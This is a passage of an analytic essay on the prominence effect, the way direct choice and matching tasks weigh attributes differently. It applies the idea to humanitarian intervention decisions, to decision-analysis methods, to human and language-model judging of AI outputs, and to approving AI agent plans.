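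Law and domestic politics make it harder to act. Wexler notes that the United Nations Charter restricts the use of force, that China and Russia blocked an approved intervention in Syria, and that a president must overcome public apathy. A president who privately favours intervention but fears the political consequences will choose what is easiest to defend, as Slovic's argument predicts, though he may know exactly what he is giving up.

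Comparing types of government might help separate these explanations. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, expects psychological biases, including the prominence effect, to influence authoritarian leaders more because fewer institutions constrain them. If the effect comes from having to justify decisions to others, it should instead be weaker in leaders who answer to fewer people. McDermott's prediction fits better with the explanation that leaders focus on security because it is an easy way to decide.

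The explanations also predict different results if leaders answered matching questions in confidence.

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Prominence effect | Matching answers favour intervention more often than choices do, even when the choices are confidential |
| Numbing | Additional victims make little difference in either task |
| Doubts about success | Both tasks favour inaction when the chance of success is low |
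| Domestic politics | Matching answers and confidential choices agree, but public choices favour inaction more often |
| Sincere priority for security | Both tasks favour security |

Such a test may be feasible with diplomats or former officials. Gregory and Slovic describe two workshops on decisions about intervention in which ambassadors and State Department staff have already taken part. The participants identified five kinds of value at stake: national security, human lives, economic costs, the reputation of the United States and regional stability. A simple conflict between security and lives leaves out the last three.

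The prominence effect could plausibly contribute to inaction, but nobody has yet shown that it occurs in these decisions. Delaney and Slovic themselves present it as a hypothesis.

### Lawyers, advocates and the Atrocities Prevention Board

Delaney and Slovic want government lawyers to counteract the effect. Lawyers advise officials at every level, and their professional rules require candid, independent advice and allow them to raise moral and political considerations. The article recommends five steps:

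- Lawyers should state whether they are advising an individual, an agency or an institution such as the presidency.
- They should put humanitarian interests in a separate part of their written advice.
- Agencies should set up a panel that lawyers can consult in confidence about ethical concerns.
- Lawyers and officials should build shared norms around the values behind the law, as well as its permissions and prohibitions.
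- Agencies should redesign meetings, for example by having officials write down their preferred option before discussion or by displaying photographs of refugees.

The article also discusses appointing an advocate for humanitarian values who would take part in the president's discussions. Delaney and Slovic recognise that other officials might then leave humanitarian concerns entirely to the advocate, or that an administration might use the advocate's presence as false proof that it takes those concerns seriously.

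They reject the easier tactic of presenting humanitarian aims as security aims, because doing so would reinforce the focus on security. Wexler also objects that troops sent to protect oil supplies or change a regime may take less care to protect civilians.

Wexler's own proposals concern the Atrocities Prevention Board, which Obama set up in 2012 with officials from several agencies. It had no dedicated budget or personnel, but its working staff met weekly and it examined risks in countries such as Kenya, Burma and Bangladesh. Wexler argues that a permanent body could keep foreign lives on the agenda throughout a decision. Public "red lines" had failed to do this in Syria, where the US government backed away from its commitment.

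Early warnings alone would not be enough, because they inform leaders without changing how much priority they give the information. Wexler therefore proposes that the board disclose more of its work, estimate the number of lives at risk and perhaps their monetary value, and open meetings with the story of someone in danger. But we can't tell from the board's record up to 2015 whether it changed any decisions. When the government did not intervene, the board may have failed to persuade it, or a full weighing of costs and benefits may have favoured staying out.

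Obama formalised the board's structure by executive order in 2016. When Delaney and Slovic published their article in 2019, the Trump administration had not said publicly whether the board would continue.

For nuclear decisions, Slovic and Lin recommend giving leaders more time, requiring a second person's consent to a launch, and having an adviser describe the likely human consequences.

Delaney and Slovic acknowledge that nobody can know the precise benefits of their remedies without studying how officials make these decisions. Some remedies, such as recording humanitarian interests separately, could be useful whatever causes inaction. The case for showing leaders photographs of refugees depends more on the cause. The photographs may help leaders who have overlooked something they care about, but if leaders have sincerely put security first, showing them the photographs would be an attempt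 to change their values.

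## Which answer should be trusted, and how can the two be reconciled?

Showing a president photographs of refugees corrects a mistake only if his choices give foreign lives too little weight by his own standards. Any other remedy for the prominence effect also depends on judging which answer was wrong, and the gap between choice and matching doesn't show which one was. Joan's matching answer implies that $10,000 of extra salary would make up for the duller job, while her choices imply $20,000. The right figure could be either of these or something in between, and there may be no right figure.

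### The case against choice

Choice, unlike matching, lets a person ignore the secondary attribute completely. If Joan cares about salary at all, there is reason to doubt a method that lets her ignore it.

Choices also shift with things that should make no difference, such as the extra televisions in Evangelidis's experiments. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports 22 studies of such influences, among them the framing of a question and the presence of an inferior option. These influences affected choices more than the amounts people said they would pay, for products as varied as baked goods, apartments and lotteries. But an answer can be consistent without revealing much about what someone wants. If she writes down roughly what a thing costs in the shops, she will give much the same figure in any context.

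In the traffic-safety problem, adjusting too little from a starting figure should have led the people who filled in a number of deaths to favour Program X, but hardly any of them did. If poor adjustment were the only fault in matching, their answers would already be too favourable to X, and the choices would be even further from what people value than they appear. This argument may not hold if matching has other faults.

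### The case against matching

People choose between options every day but are seldom asked for the number that would make two options equally good. Some of the numbers they give are hard to believe. For example, the average answer in the COVID-19 version of the traffic problem implies a very low value for a life.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, measured how much the starting figure distorts matching. Their 336 participants, from six European countries, considered apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. Rent was the most important attribute for 85% of them. In one set of questions, participants started with an apartment that was worst on every attribute and stated how much the most important attribute would have to improve to equal a full improvement in another.

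If a participant thinks a €300 cut in rent is as good as living 400 metres closer to the shops, but starts at the top rent of €1,500 and stops at €1,300, she would seem to value the shorter walk at only €200, and rent would get too much weight. The second set of questions asked how much each of the other attributes would have to improve to match a full improvement in the least important one. On average, the most important attribute got 59% of the weight from the first set and 55% from the second, while the middle attribute got 27% and 33%. These differences are small, but for one participant the weight of the middle attribute differed by 66 percentage points.

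Some people won't give a usable number, as the many excluded valuations in Persson and colleagues' health study show. If the people who refuse to put a number on safety are the ones who care most about it, leaving them out makes the matching results understate how much the whole group values safety.

Analysts who ask people to state weights directly face another problem, range insensitivity, which Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin discuss in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*. The weight price deserves depends on how much the prices differ. If two cars differ by $100, price should hardly count, even for a buyer who is careful with money. People who think of importance in general terms don't adjust their weights enough when the range changes. A matching question should help because it states the actual values, but someone who answers from a general feeling that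 lives matter more than money could still write much the same figure whether seven lives are at stake or 70.

### Is there a settled preference to find?

Both cases assume that Joan has a true rate of exchange between interest and salary, and that one of the tasks distorts it. But many psychologists think that people often work out their preferences only when someone asks. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*: people construct preferences when a kind of decision is new to them and develop stable ones with experience.

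They tested this with unpleasant noises, which 84 students had presumably never had to choose between. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, and points were worth money. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second heard them. A third chose between each noise and a version that earned fewer points but was otherwise the same, and a fourth faced real tradeoffs. All the students then compared every pair of ten new noises. Preferences settled fastest among those who had faced real tradeoffs.

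Stable preferences aren't necessarily good ones. Joan could become very consistent by taking the more interesting job out of habit, without ever considering what she gives up. The noise experiment involved only choices, so it doesn't show whether experience would bring choices closer to the answers people give in matching tasks.

If the task-goal account in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* is right, people construct their answers for a different purpose in each task, so it makes little sense to call either answer a distorted report of a true preference. We can still ask which way of deciding is better. A person might want a method that takes into account everything she cares about, gives an answer she would stand by after seeing its consequences, and treats similar decisions alike.

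Treating similar decisions alike matters in public spending even if nobody has a settled preference. Suppose a ministry spends an extra $43 million to save 70 lives on the roads and turns down a hospital program that would save 107 for the same money. It could have saved 37 more lives at no extra cost, whatever the true value of a life is.

### When people see their own contradiction

In a small study described in their 1988 paper, Tversky and colleagues also let people judge for themselves. Thirty-two people in a seminar gave both a matching answer and a choice, and 21 of them contradicted themselves in the predicted direction. When they learned of the contradiction, all 21 moved their matching answer towards their choice, and a few reversed the choice.

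The changes may mean that both answers were wrong, in opposite directions, and that people trusted their choices more. But Tversky and colleagues acknowledged that they might be a routine compromise rather than the result of serious thought, and there is good reason to suspect this. People can adjust a number slightly, but they can change a choice between two options only by reversing it. Suppose Joan has written $70,000 for the duller job but has turned it down at $75,000. If she feels she ought to compromise, she can raise her figure to $73,000, which moves it towards her choice, although the two still conflict. Lowering the figure would make the contradiction worse. Almost any willingness to revise would therefore produce the pattern in the seminar, whichever answer was closer to what people valued.

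It would be more informative to know how many people changed their figures enough to remove the contradiction, and whether they applied the new rate of exchange to a later decision.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure on a larger scale. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about retirement investments, showed them which of their choices broke standard rules of rational choice, and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices fitted almost all the rules better. This suggests that many people regard such inconsistencies as mistakes once they see them. It doesn't show whether choice or matching is closer to their values, because the students compared one choice with another.

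### Agents who know the right answer

Huber and colleagues avoided the problem of not knowing people's values by giving them someone else's to follow. In their first experiment, 80 business students acted for a company that sold ski holidays. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each of five attributes. The most important had 36% of the weight, and the others had 28%, 16%, 11% and 9%. The students earned $10 plus about $5 more, depending on how accurately they followed these values. After some training, each student made 18 choices among three holidays, rated 18 single holidays and answered 18 matching questions. In every matching question, they filled in a value for the most important attribute.

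One training question asked what price would make a holiday with a 90% chance of excellent snow as good as a $300 holiday with a 50% chance. The price range, $300 to $900, had a weight of 36, and the range of snow chances had a weight of 16. The better snow was therefore worth 16/36 of $600, or about $267, and the program gave $570 as the correct answer. A student who answered $480 would have given price more importance than the company did.

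A second experiment, with 60 students, used more complicated values. For some attributes, going from the worst level to the middle one was worth more than going from the middle to the best, and for others less. The table shows how far the students' answers departed from the company's values.

| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the most important attribute, first experiment | −7% | −9% | +46% |
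| Weight of the most important attribute, second experiment | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Weight of the step from worst to middle level, first experiment | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| Weight of the step from worst to middle level, second experiment | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Confidence out of 100, first experiment | 63 | 57 | 43 |
| Seconds per answer, first experiment | 19 | 11 | 26 |

Students who chose gave the most important attribute slightly too little weight, though not by a statistically significant amount, and treated the top three attributes as more equal than they were. In matching, students gave the most important attribute 46% too much weight, about 53% of the total instead of 36%.

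When matching, the students followed the company's weights closely, except on the attribute they were adjusting. Huber and colleagues infer that employees who put a dollar value on two health benefits will probably undervalue both but get their relative value about right.

When choosing, the students made a different mistake: they paid too much attention to bad features. In the first experiment, going from the worst level of an attribute to the middle one should have accounted for half of the attribute's value, but in choices it accounted for about 70%. The students still felt more confident about their choices than about their other answers, so confidence is a poor guide to which task to trust.

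These experiments don't establish that choice is right and matching wrong in the traffic-safety problem. The most important attribute got more weight in matching than in choice, which is the reverse of the prominence effect, so the experiments can't show which task is at fault when the effect occurs. The students also answered in the units of the most important attribute. If they had filled in values for the least important one, that attribute might have gained weight instead. And they had five attributes to consider, with the correct weights in view throughout.

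Huber and colleagues distinguish between forming a view of what matters and expressing it in a particular task, and they tested only the second stage. People who know what each attribute is worth can apparently choose without exaggerating the most important one. Joan has no bars on a screen showing her these values, so her choices may favour interest because she hasn't worked out what it is worth to her. If so, she could try working out the weights first and keeping them in front of her while she chooses.

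### Working through a tradeoff

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make difficult decisions, have developed several ways to reconcile the two answers. Suppose a town official has to choose between two road-safety plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries prevented | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Cost | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Length of roadworks | 10 months | 4 months | 6 months |

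If she thinks only of the prominent attribute, she will take Plan A. To weight the attributes by their actual ranges, as in the procedure that Sun and colleagues studied, she would do the following:

1. She imagines a plan with the worst value on every attribute, which would prevent 14 injuries, cost $5 million and take 10 months.
2. She decides which attribute she would improve to its best value if she could improve only one. She picks injuries.
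3. She states how many more injuries the imaginary plan would have to prevent to be as good as one that cost $2 million instead. Suppose she says five. She does the same for cutting the roadworks to four months, and says two.
4. The full ranges of the three attributes are therefore worth six, five and two injuries to her. Dividing each by the total of 13 gives weights of about 46%, 38% and 15%.

Plan A is better only on injuries, so it scores 46%. Plan B is better on the other two attributes and scores 54%. Injuries are still the most important attribute, but the other two together outweigh them. If someone had just asked her how important injuries are, she might have said 70%, which would favour Plan A but ignore how little the plans differ. The calculation assumes that she values each prevented injury equally.

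She could reach the same answer without weights by using even swaps, which Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa introduced in *Even swaps* (1998). She would make the options equal on one attribute at a time, offsetting each change with a change in another attribute.

1. She shortens Plan A's roadworks to four months. This is worth two injuries to her, so she lowers the number that Plan A prevents from 20 to 18. Both plans now take four months, and she can cross out roadworks.
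2. She cuts Plan A's cost to $2 million, which is worth five injuries, and lowers the number it prevents from 18 to 13. She can now cross out cost.
3. What remains is a comparison between preventing 13 injuries and preventing 14, so she takes Plan B.

A simpler aid is to show the cost of each unit gained, calculated as in the traffic-safety problem. Plan A prevents six more injuries than Plan B for $3 million more, or $500,000 each. The official's answers imply a value of $600,000 per injury, since she thought preventing five was worth $3 million. Plan A is therefore worth the money if only money and injuries matter. But she considers the longer roadworks as bad as two injuries, or $1.2 million. Including them raises the cost to $700,000 per injury prevented, which is more than the $600,000 she thinks it is worth. Cost per unit can therefore mislead if it leaves out an attribute that people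 care about.

### Asking both ways

These methods rely on answers from matching tasks, so they share the faults of matching. To check for errors in both directions, the official could also make a direct choice and compare it with the matching answer.

She should choose before doing any arithmetic. Suppose she picks Plan A. She then answers two matching questions, one that leaves Plan A's cost blank and one that leaves blank the number of injuries it prevents. If her answers fit the rates above, she will write $4.4 million and 21 injuries, and both answers favour Plan B.

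But suppose she starts from Plan B's figures and adjusts too little, writing $4 million and 19 injuries. The cost answer favours Plan B, because Plan A costs more than $4 million, but the injury answer favours Plan A, because it prevents more than 19 injuries. The two errors go in opposite directions, so her real view probably lies between the answers, and her matching is too imprecise to overrule her choice. If both answers favour Plan B, she has more reason to doubt her choice.

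To reconcile her two answers, she needs to see what each one implies. If she values the shorter roadworks at $1.2 million, choosing Plan A makes sense only if preventing an injury is worth at least $700,000, but her earlier answers put it at $600,000. She can ask which figure she would be willing to use for the town's next safety plan, and then change whichever answer doesn't fit. If she just split the difference, at $650,000 an injury, Plan B would still win, so she would be reversing her choice without a reason.

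Anderson and Clemen, in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, train people before this kind of reconciliation. People first practise on unrelated problems, applying values that the analyst gives them, much as the students did with ski holidays. They then construct their own tradeoffs and reconcile the answers that conflict.

### Do the methods work?

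In an experiment reported in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) found that different sequences of even swaps systematically led people to different final choices. They traced this to two biases. People gave extra weight to the attribute they adjusted to compensate for a change in another, and to any attribute on which they were accepting a loss.

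The official measured both swaps in injuries. If that made each injury count for 30% more than it should, she would have set the lower cost and shorter roadworks equal to about 5.4 injuries in total instead of seven, and Plan A's advantage of six injuries would have been enough to win. She could measure the swaps in money instead, but then the same bias would make Plan B's lead look too large.

Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020), in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, suggest arranging the steps so that such errors cancel out. One technique is to make every swap against an attribute on which the options don't differ. If average journey times are the same under both plans, the official could express the differences in injuries, cost and roadworks as minutes of journey time. Any extra weight on journey time would then shrink all three differences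 in the same proportion and leave the order of the plans unchanged. Other techniques are comparing every option with an imaginary average one, changing the reference option, and starting again after eliminating the weakest options.

Lahtinen and colleagues tested these techniques on simulated decision makers with both biases, for problems with three to eight attributes and two to eight options. The standard form of even swaps gave the same result as an unbiased process in 86% of cases. The improved versions did so in 92% to 98%, but the best of them needed about twice as many swaps. The techniques worked against the biases the researchers built into the simulation, but the prominence effect was not one of them. The simulation can't show whether the techniques reduce that effect, or how well they work on people.

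Sun and colleagues also combined their two sets of questions, which gave the most important attribute an average weight of 58%, between the 59% and 55% from the separate sets. They interpret this as a reduction in bias. Combining the sets is a sensible precaution, but a combined estimate will tend to fall between the two separate ones whether or not it is less biased, and nobody knew the participants' true weights.

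None of these tests compares choice with matching before and after people use a method, so they don't show how much of the gap a method would close. Some earlier results are discouraging. Practice reduced but did not eliminate reversals in Sánchez Martínez and colleagues' health experiment, and matching in the same session did not reliably weaken the effect in Selart's. Baron and Ubel's participants still wanted to change a priority list that was based on their own judgments, so people may not accept what follows from the figures even after seeing them.

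## Do people judge AI outputs differently when comparing them than when rating them?

Whether people rate or compare answers also matters to developers of AI language models, who train and test their models on large numbers of human judgments. Some judgments are ratings of single answers. Others are pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same request, sometimes with the option of a tie. Developers often use these judgments to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a confident tone counts for more in comparisons than in ratings, a model trained on comparisons will learn to sound more confident than one trained on ratings.

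Some developers collect both ratings and comparisons. The annotators in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) first score each answer on its own for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare answers to give an overall preference.

A pairwise comparison is a form of choice, but rating is not the same as matching. Montgomery and colleagues found that the prominent attribute counted almost as much in some ratings as in choices, so a study that contrasts comparisons with ratings could miss a prominence effect present in both.

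### Early evidence of disagreement

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same answers in pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also did both tasks. The answer with the higher rating in a pair counted as the preferred one.

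| Result for a pair of answers | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only one method gave a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The methods favoured opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods therefore disagreed about 59% of the time for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) But most of the disagreements involved a tie. Among people, only about one pair in seven showed a true reversal.

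Much of the rest could be noise. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit given when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the method made no more difference than changing the person. The method could still have a real effect, because the table combines several people's answers, which should be steadier than one person's.

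People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found a similar problem in two sets of human ratings, where people routinely gave very similar material scores at least 15 points apart.

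### Which qualities gained weight?

According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. If accuracy is the prominent attribute, that would look like a prominence effect. However, the paper's main worked example suggests the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, following a long list of rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of them called the other answer "kind of boring". The people who rated the answers gave the longer one 2 out of 7, because it broke so many rules, and the shorter one 4.

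In this example, following the instructions counted for less when people compared answers than when they rated them. One example can't establish a pattern, and people showed no general preference for length in the wider data. The answers they preferred in comparisons and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words.

Whether people compared or rated the answers affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, they preferred the comparison-trained reward model's picks 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2% of the time. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model's picks did very slightly better. A developer who trains and tests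 a model by the same method may therefore overestimate how much it has improved.

### Lawyers judging legal work

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of experts, *JudgmentBench*. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one practising lawyers then compared outputs in pairs for some tasks, and for others scored each output against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each.

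Lawyers who compared outputs favoured the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment instead of 4.7.

The better outputs were usually longer, so the lawyers may have been responding to length. To test this, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. If that share holds across all the comparisons, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 points above an even split. Without those 11 points, lawyers comparing outputs would favour the better one about 56% of the time, close to the rubric's 54%. But a longer legal memo may be better because it covers more, so this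 doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Length may also have affected the rubric scores.

The study can't show a prominence effect, because the outputs didn't involve a tradeoff. Yang and colleagues set all six attributes, such as precision and completeness, to the same level in each output. The excellent version was meant to be better on every attribute, so neither the lawyers' judgments nor the rubric scoring required weighing one attribute against another. A rubric also fixes the weights in advance, whereas someone giving an overall rating can choose them.

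Comparing may help most with qualities that are hard to judge in isolation. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both rated and compared paintings. In 14 of 15 groups of judgments, they agreed with one another more when comparing than when rating. The gain in agreement was largest for overall quality and artistic mood, and smallest for colour. But higher agreement alone doesn't show that mood counted for more in their overall verdicts when they compared paintings.

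Superficial features also influence ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's ratings of AI answers with features of the text. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher on average, compared with only 3.7 points for the same increase in relevance to the request. Longer answers may have contained more useful material, but the result is a reason not to treat ratings as a neutral standard.

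### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the outputs of other models. An experimenter can give such a judge an explicit criterion, which makes it easier to see whether that criterion counts for less when the judge compares outputs than when it rates them.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested several judges on 319 difficult pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer followed the instructions, while the other looked impressive but didn't follow them. The judges' rules put instruction-following first. The table shows how often they favoured the answer people had marked as better, along with results for 358 ordinary pairs.

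| Judge | Difficult pairs: scores | Difficult pairs: comparisons | Ordinary pairs: scores | Ordinary pairs: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Comparison did worse than rating only when a superficially attractive answer competed with a correct one. Jeong and colleagues asked the judges to explain their verdicts and examined 100 that were wrong. In 64 of them, the judge had accurately described what was wrong with the answer it then chose.

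They also had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the difficult pairs rose from 36% to 54%. When it wrote the same kind of analysis with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 38%. It had to choose between the answers both times, so having to choose can't explain the difference. At least for this model, seeing the answers together during the analysis seems to have lowered accuracy more than having to choose did. For GPT-4o, separate analysis made almost no difference.

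In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers, found which one a judge preferred, and rewrote the other to be more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, while trying to keep its content the same. They tested four judge models from the Llama and Qwen families. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately. A neutral rewrite would show how many of these switches had nothing to do with style.

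Some of the gap may come from how judges handle ties. In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. They gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when rating them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though ties were allowed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls this kind of pattern a pairwise–pointwise gap, in which verdicts look decisive although the scores barely differ. An assertive tone might then work only as a tie-breaker, like the "women first" rule that people may use when two medical projects are equally good.

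Tie-breaking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a further test, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the instructions with an assertive one that broke one, two or all three of them. The judges had no tie to break, because one answer was clearly better by the criterion they had to use. Yet comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions, while accuracy based on separate scores hardly changed.

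Coarse scores can also create disagreements without any change in weights. If a judge gives two answers 4 out of 5 but would have given them 3.6 and 4.4 on a finer scale, a comparison will reveal a preference that the scores hide. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that scores and comparisons conflicted in 28% of pairs for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, counting ties. When they used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, the conflicts fell to 23% and 15%. The size of the scale explains part of the disagreement, and random variation could explain some of the rest.

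The judges in these three studies are now old models, and the table suggests that stronger models are less easily misled. Yang and colleagues tested eight more models, including GPT-5.4, as judges of the legal work, and all of them identified the better output more often by comparing than by using the rubric. But those outputs weren't designed to look better than they were, so the result doesn't show that newer judges resist a misleading style.

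### Prominence, ease of comparison or superficial appeal?

In the experiments with misleading answers, the judge's instructions made one attribute both the most important and the easiest to defend. A prominence effect should have given that attribute more weight in comparisons than in ratings, but it got less. However, rating is an imperfect substitute for matching.

Two other explanations fit better. Tone may be easier to compare than correctness, since a reader can see at once which answer sounds more confident but has to check the facts in each. Or judges may be drawn to superficial features even when the important attribute is just as easy to compare. In 64 verdicts, the judge described the flaw and then ignored it, which favours the second explanation. This evidence is weak, however, because a language model's stated reasons may not reflect what determined its verdict.

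An experiment could separate the three explanations by making accuracy easier to compare. Suppose people consider two AI-written summaries of a medical report, one plainly written and the other more confident but less accurate. A separate group has said that accuracy matters more than tone. Some participants have to find the errors themselves, while others see a verified list and count of errors beside each summary. In both conditions, some participants choose between the summaries and others do a matching task.

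| Explanation | Participants find the errors themselves | Participants see the error counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | Accuracy gains weight in choice | Accuracy gains weight in choice |
| Ease of comparison | Tone gains weight in choice | Tone's gain shrinks or disappears |
| Superficial appeal | Tone gains weight in choice | Tone still gains weight in choice |

In the matching task, participants could say how many errors the confident summary would have to contain to be exactly as good as the plain one. Suppose the plain summary has one error and the confident one has three. Someone who answers "four" prefers the confident summary, because its three errors are fewer than the four that would make the two equally good. If most matching answers are above three but most people choose the plain summary, accuracy has more weight in choice than in matching.

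A third group should rate both summaries on the same page, to separate the effect of seeing them together from the effect of having to choose. In a similar test, Bansal and colleagues found that ratings of answers shown in pairs disagreed with ratings of single answers in 58% of cases, about as often as comparisons did. But without a measure of how often people give the same answer the same rating twice, the disagreement could again be noise.

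### Do language models show a prominence effect themselves?

No published study seems to have had language models both choose and match, so whether they show a prominence effect is an open question. The nearest work compares models' stated principles with their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asked GPT and Gemini models which general principle should guide a decision, then gave them specific situations. Their choices often departed from the principle they had endorsed. But like the presidents' speeches, such principles don't specify how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another, so they provide no trade-off rate to compare with the choices.

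Any test of models would also have to control for the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented pairs of options in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one option was better in every respect, but it happened in 14% of pairs that involved a tradeoff and 42% of pairs designed to be equally good. Slovic's original method, in which people choose between options they have already matched, would therefore be risky with language models, because position has the most influence when the options are equal. It would be safer to have some runs of a model choose between two options and separate runs match the same two, as in the traffic-safety problem, provided that each option comes first half the time.

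## Which tradeoffs between AI plans would a direct choice distort?

People still decide what many AI agents do, often by approving a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, an agent that writes software, has a "plan mode" in which it explores the code and writes a plan before editing anything. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work without routine prompts, approve it but review every edit, or ask for more planning. Salesforce's *Plan Mode* describes a similar step for another coding agent. In both products, the user sees one plan at a time.

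Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that some AI models produce varied plans, independent critics help people select one, and other agents carry it out in small steps within a budget and a schedule. In travel planning, for example, a system suggests several trips, the traveller picks one, and the system makes the bookings. Separating the roles should make flaws in any one model less dangerous, but someone still has to decide how much of one attribute to give up for another.

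The prominence effect could influence how users choose between AI plans. No published study seems to have compared choice with matching for plans written by AI, so the predictions below rest on experiments about other decisions. These predictions apply mainly to plans shown side by side. The effect may also occur when a user sees a single plan, since Selart found it when people accepted or rejected options one at a time, but there is less evidence for this.

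### Four predictions

When one plan is safer and the other is cheaper or faster, an approver will probably choose the safer plan more often than her matching answers would imply, as people did with road-safety programs and medical treatments. This prediction requires that she considers harm more important than cost or delay and trusts the risk estimates. Evangelidis's work on disaster donations suggests that people neglect an important figure if they doubt it, and an approver may well doubt a risk estimate from the system that wrote the plan while accepting the stated price. The prediction is also better supported for cost than for delay, because most of the matching experiments used money.

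Direct choice could distort the tradeoff between eliminating one risk and achieving a larger total reduction. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of losing customer data and a 10% chance of an equally harmful outage. Plan A eliminates the first risk, and Plan B cuts the second to 4%. Plan B prevents three times as many expected incidents, but only Plan A brings a risk to zero. Direct choice should favour Plan A more than matching does if the plans list the risks separately and describe them as harms, since the attraction of zero disappeared when Zhang and Slovic described outcomes as lives saved.

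This is the least certain of the four predictions. If each plan also states the total risk, the total may become the prominent attribute. In Erlandsson's experiments, saving everyone in a small group was less popular when participants chose between options than when they rated them.

**Visible quality against speed.** The typists' employers in Slovic's work preferred neat pages to fast typing, partly because other people would see the pages. Someone choosing between two plans for a public report should similarly favour the one with the more polished result if readers will see the report but not how long it took. This preference probably depends on seeing a sample first. If the plans promise only "high quality" but state the delivery time in hours, time is easier to compare, and Nowlis and Simonson found that easily compared attributes had more influence on choices than on ratings.

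**Benefits now against larger benefits later.** Erlandsson's participants favoured treating four patients now over six in a year more often when they chose between the two projects than when they rated them. A city official choosing between AI plans would therefore probably lean towards cooling centres that save lives this summer over a flood barrier that would save more lives later. The preference almost vanished when people rated only one project, so the official would need to see both plans to show it. The experiments involved a delay of a year, so they are weak evidence about tradeoffs affecting people not yet born. An official whose job is to protect future residents might find the flood barrier easier to defend.

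### When speed is easier to defend than safety

Safety gains weight in choice only if the approver sees it as the prominent attribute. A guide from Anthropic suggests measuring the use of approved plans by how many changes merge into the main code after the first attempt, how long merging takes after approval, and how much rework follows. An engineer whose manager watches these figures would find it easier to defend a plan that works the first time and finishes quickly than an extra week of security testing against an attack that may never come. If task success or speed is the prominent attribute for her, she will give safety less weight when she chooses than when she matches.

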